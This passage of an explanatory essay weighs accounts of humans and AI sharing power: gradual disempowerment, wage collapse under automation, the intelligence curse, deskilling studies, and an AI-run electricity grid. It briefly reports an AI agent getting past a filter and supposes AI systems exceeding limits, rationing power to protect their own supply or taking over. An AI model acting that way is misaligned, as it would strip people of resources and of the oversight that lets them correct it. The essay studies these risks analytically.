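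People would presumably notice some of this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each change makes the others harder to resist. A company that replaces its staff has more money to spend on lobbying, and its former staff have less. A business or country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. This could happen without anyone being malicious, and with each AI system doing what its owner asked. Gradual replacement is therefore a particular problem for LeCun's account, because people could go on setting every machine's goals and still end up with a society that does little for most people.

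How bad that would be depends on whether people lose only their influence or also their livelihood. In the milder case, they are rich and live on dividends or state payments, but the economy mostly serves goals other than theirs. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford food even though total output is higher than ever.

### Why wages might rise before they collapse

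Rising wages may not be a reliable sign that people will stay needed. Kulveit and colleagues plot a path, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, on which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. A small economy with invented numbers shows how that can happen. It has 100 workers, and machines that can do as much work as another 900 workers, but only in tasks that engineers have automated. Every product requires all the tasks, in fixed proportions.

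| Share of tasks that only people can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1 |

When machines can do half the tasks, the 100 workers concentrate on the other half and output doubles. When machines can do all but 10 per cent of the tasks, the economy needs all 100 workers for the remainder, and losing one would cut output by 10 units. When the remainder falls to 5 per cent, the economy needs only 50 workers for it. The other 50 work alongside the machines, where an extra person adds no more output than an extra machine. Competition then drives everyone's wage down to what a machine earns for the same work, which is the limit that Restrepo describes.

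In this example, nobody could tell from the rising wages that a collapse was near. Real economies have many kinds of workers and would adjust less abruptly, so wages may fall gradually instead. The best objection is that the list of tasks isn't fixed. Mohseni cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo in which the economy keeps creating new tasks for people. If new tasks kept the human share above 10 per cent in the example, wages would never collapse. New tasks appeared with earlier machines, and this could happen again. But people would have to learn the new tasks faster than AI does, and an AI that can do nearly everything else may soon learn them too.

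### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to those in power. Some oil-rich countries have corrupt governments and poor citizens. One common explanation is that rulers who live off oil gain little by investing in their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many more governments and companies in this position, since they could get what they want from machines.

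Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. If they are right, the curse is far from automatic even for oil.

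However, every oil state in their data still needed people to serve as soldiers, clerks and police. Norway's government also gets much of its revenue from people who work. AI that could do all those jobs would remove this need for people, which oil never did, so we can't tell from the historical record whether good institutions would survive without it. Norway's experience does suggest that the quality of institutions when the money arrives matters a lot.

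### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, offers the best general objection to gradual disempowerment. He says that in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But history contains strikes, revolts, moral panics and sudden changes of law. He argues that people's reaction to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as the AI itself, may cause the most serious disruptions, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

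This is a strong reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. A strike works because someone needs the strikers, so opposition that relies on labour gets weaker as AI takes over the work. Voting and protest can stay effective for longer, but they also depend on officials and police who are willing to listen. People's reactions could even speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then have to automate, so the belief makes itself true, as it can with the bank. If Jedlička is right about the power of expectations, both early opposition and early resignation could have a large effect.

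### Do people need AI more than they did?

People also become easier to replace, and worse at giving orders, if they forget how to do the work. Some evidence suggests that this can happen quickly. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study did not assign patients at random, so some of the drop may reflect differences in who was examined or in how busy the clinics were.

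*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students scored 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. They had never mastered the material, so they had failed to learn a skill rather than lost an old one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which shows that how much people come to depend on AI is partly up to its designers.

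Two studies of narrow skills bear on whether the relationship is getting more balanced, though they can't show how dependent whole societies have become. On Emerson's account, people now have a large advantage, because AI depends on them for nearly everything physical, while most people could still manage without AI. More balance would shrink that advantage. To use invented numbers, if AI's dependence is 10 out of 10 and people's is 2, people's advantage is 8. If AI's dependence falls to 8 while people's rises to 7, the advantage is only 1.

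For now, companies get most of the advantage, since today's AI systems don't bargain on their own behalf. LeCun, who also worries about this, told TIME that assistants will one day supply people's entire information diet, and that nobody should depend in this way on a closed system owned by one firm. Open models would reduce people's dependence on any one company by letting them change supplier, but a doctor who can no longer find an adenoma unaided would still need some AI.

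### The three accounts side by side

| | Human control | Mutual dependence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | Whoever owns or governs the AI | Each side has its own goals and has to bargain | AI systems, or institutions that no longer need most people |
| What protects people? | The authority to give orders and switch systems off | What AI would lose if people stopped helping | Only care for people, or laws that somebody still enforces |
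| What does growing capability do to that protection? | Makes orders harder to check and switching off more costly | Weakens it as AI learns to do what people supply | Makes people easier to ignore and resistance harder |
| What does failure look like? | AI exceeds its limits, or its owners use it against everyone else | People keep the AI running on terms worse than life before AI | Sudden: people are killed or overpowered. Gradual: they lose income and influence while the economy grows |
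| What would count against the account? | AI systems keep breaking limits after their makers have repaired the known faults | People get no better treatment where AI needs them more | AI does most of the work for decades, and people's wages, votes and public services hold up |

The 2026 incidents are some evidence against being confident in human control, because an OpenAI agent got past a filter in September, after the company had tightened its safeguards. Mutual dependence and replacement are harder to test, because no AI system yet negotiates over what it needs, and none does most of the work in a large economy.

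The accounts also aren't as separate as the columns suggest. According to The Decoder, LeCun has said that AI would live in symbiosis with people, who would dictate its goals, which combines mutual dependence with human control. An off switch is a tool of control, but it also gives people leverage, since a system that pursues any goal loses something when it is off. A company can have complete control of its AI while AI replaces the rest of the population.

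### An electricity grid run by AI

Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid. The system decides which power stations run, how much to charge and where to send repair crews.

On LeCun's account, the government tells the AI running the power grid to keep bills low and never to cut off a hospital, and the AI's design makes it obey. But it could still do harm that the government forgot to rule out. In a heatwave, the cheapest way to avoid a blackout might be to cut off a district full of old people with no air conditioning. Russell's machine would be unsure whether people wanted that, so it would ask. It would also let an engineer overrule it if it thought engineers were usually right.

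Under mutual dependence, the government worries less about the wording. The AI runs on electricity from the same grid as everyone else, and only human crews can repair the lines. If it treated the crews badly enough, they could stop work, and it would lose power too. But this mainly protects the crews, since an AI that cared only about its own supply might keep the power on in their neighbourhoods and ration it everywhere else.

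Replacement could come suddenly, if robots took over the repairs and the AI then kept all the electricity for its own computers. It could also come through electricity prices, even with the AI following orders throughout. If data centres will pay 40 cents for power that households can buy at 20, a grid company that wants to maximise its revenue will sell to the data centres. A government that gets most of its taxes from them may not object.

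The same grid could shift from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding it should. The table shows the share of normal demand each side could supply for a year, again using invented figures.

| Year | People and AI together | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 30 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

In year 1, people are in control because they can switch the AI off and lose little. By year 10, the engineers who could balance the grid by hand have retired. People still have the legal authority to switch the AI off, but doing so would black out most of the country, so in practice the two sides depend on each other. In year 20, robots can do part of the repair work. If that kept supply at sixty per cent of normal, many homes would be dark, but the data centres might have plenty. By year 30, the AI can run the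 grid without people. Whether people still get electricity then depends on what the AI values and on who can still make it obey the law.

Customers wouldn't notice these changes, because the first column stays the same. The government would find out only by measuring the other two. It could, for example, make the company run part of the grid by hand for one weekend a year. These drills would cost money and cause occasional blackouts, and the company would have a better case for dropping them every year. But they would maintain a staff who knew how to run the grid, and could move it back from mutual dependence towards human control. Starting the drills would be far easier in year 5 than in year 15, when there might be nobody left to teach the staff.
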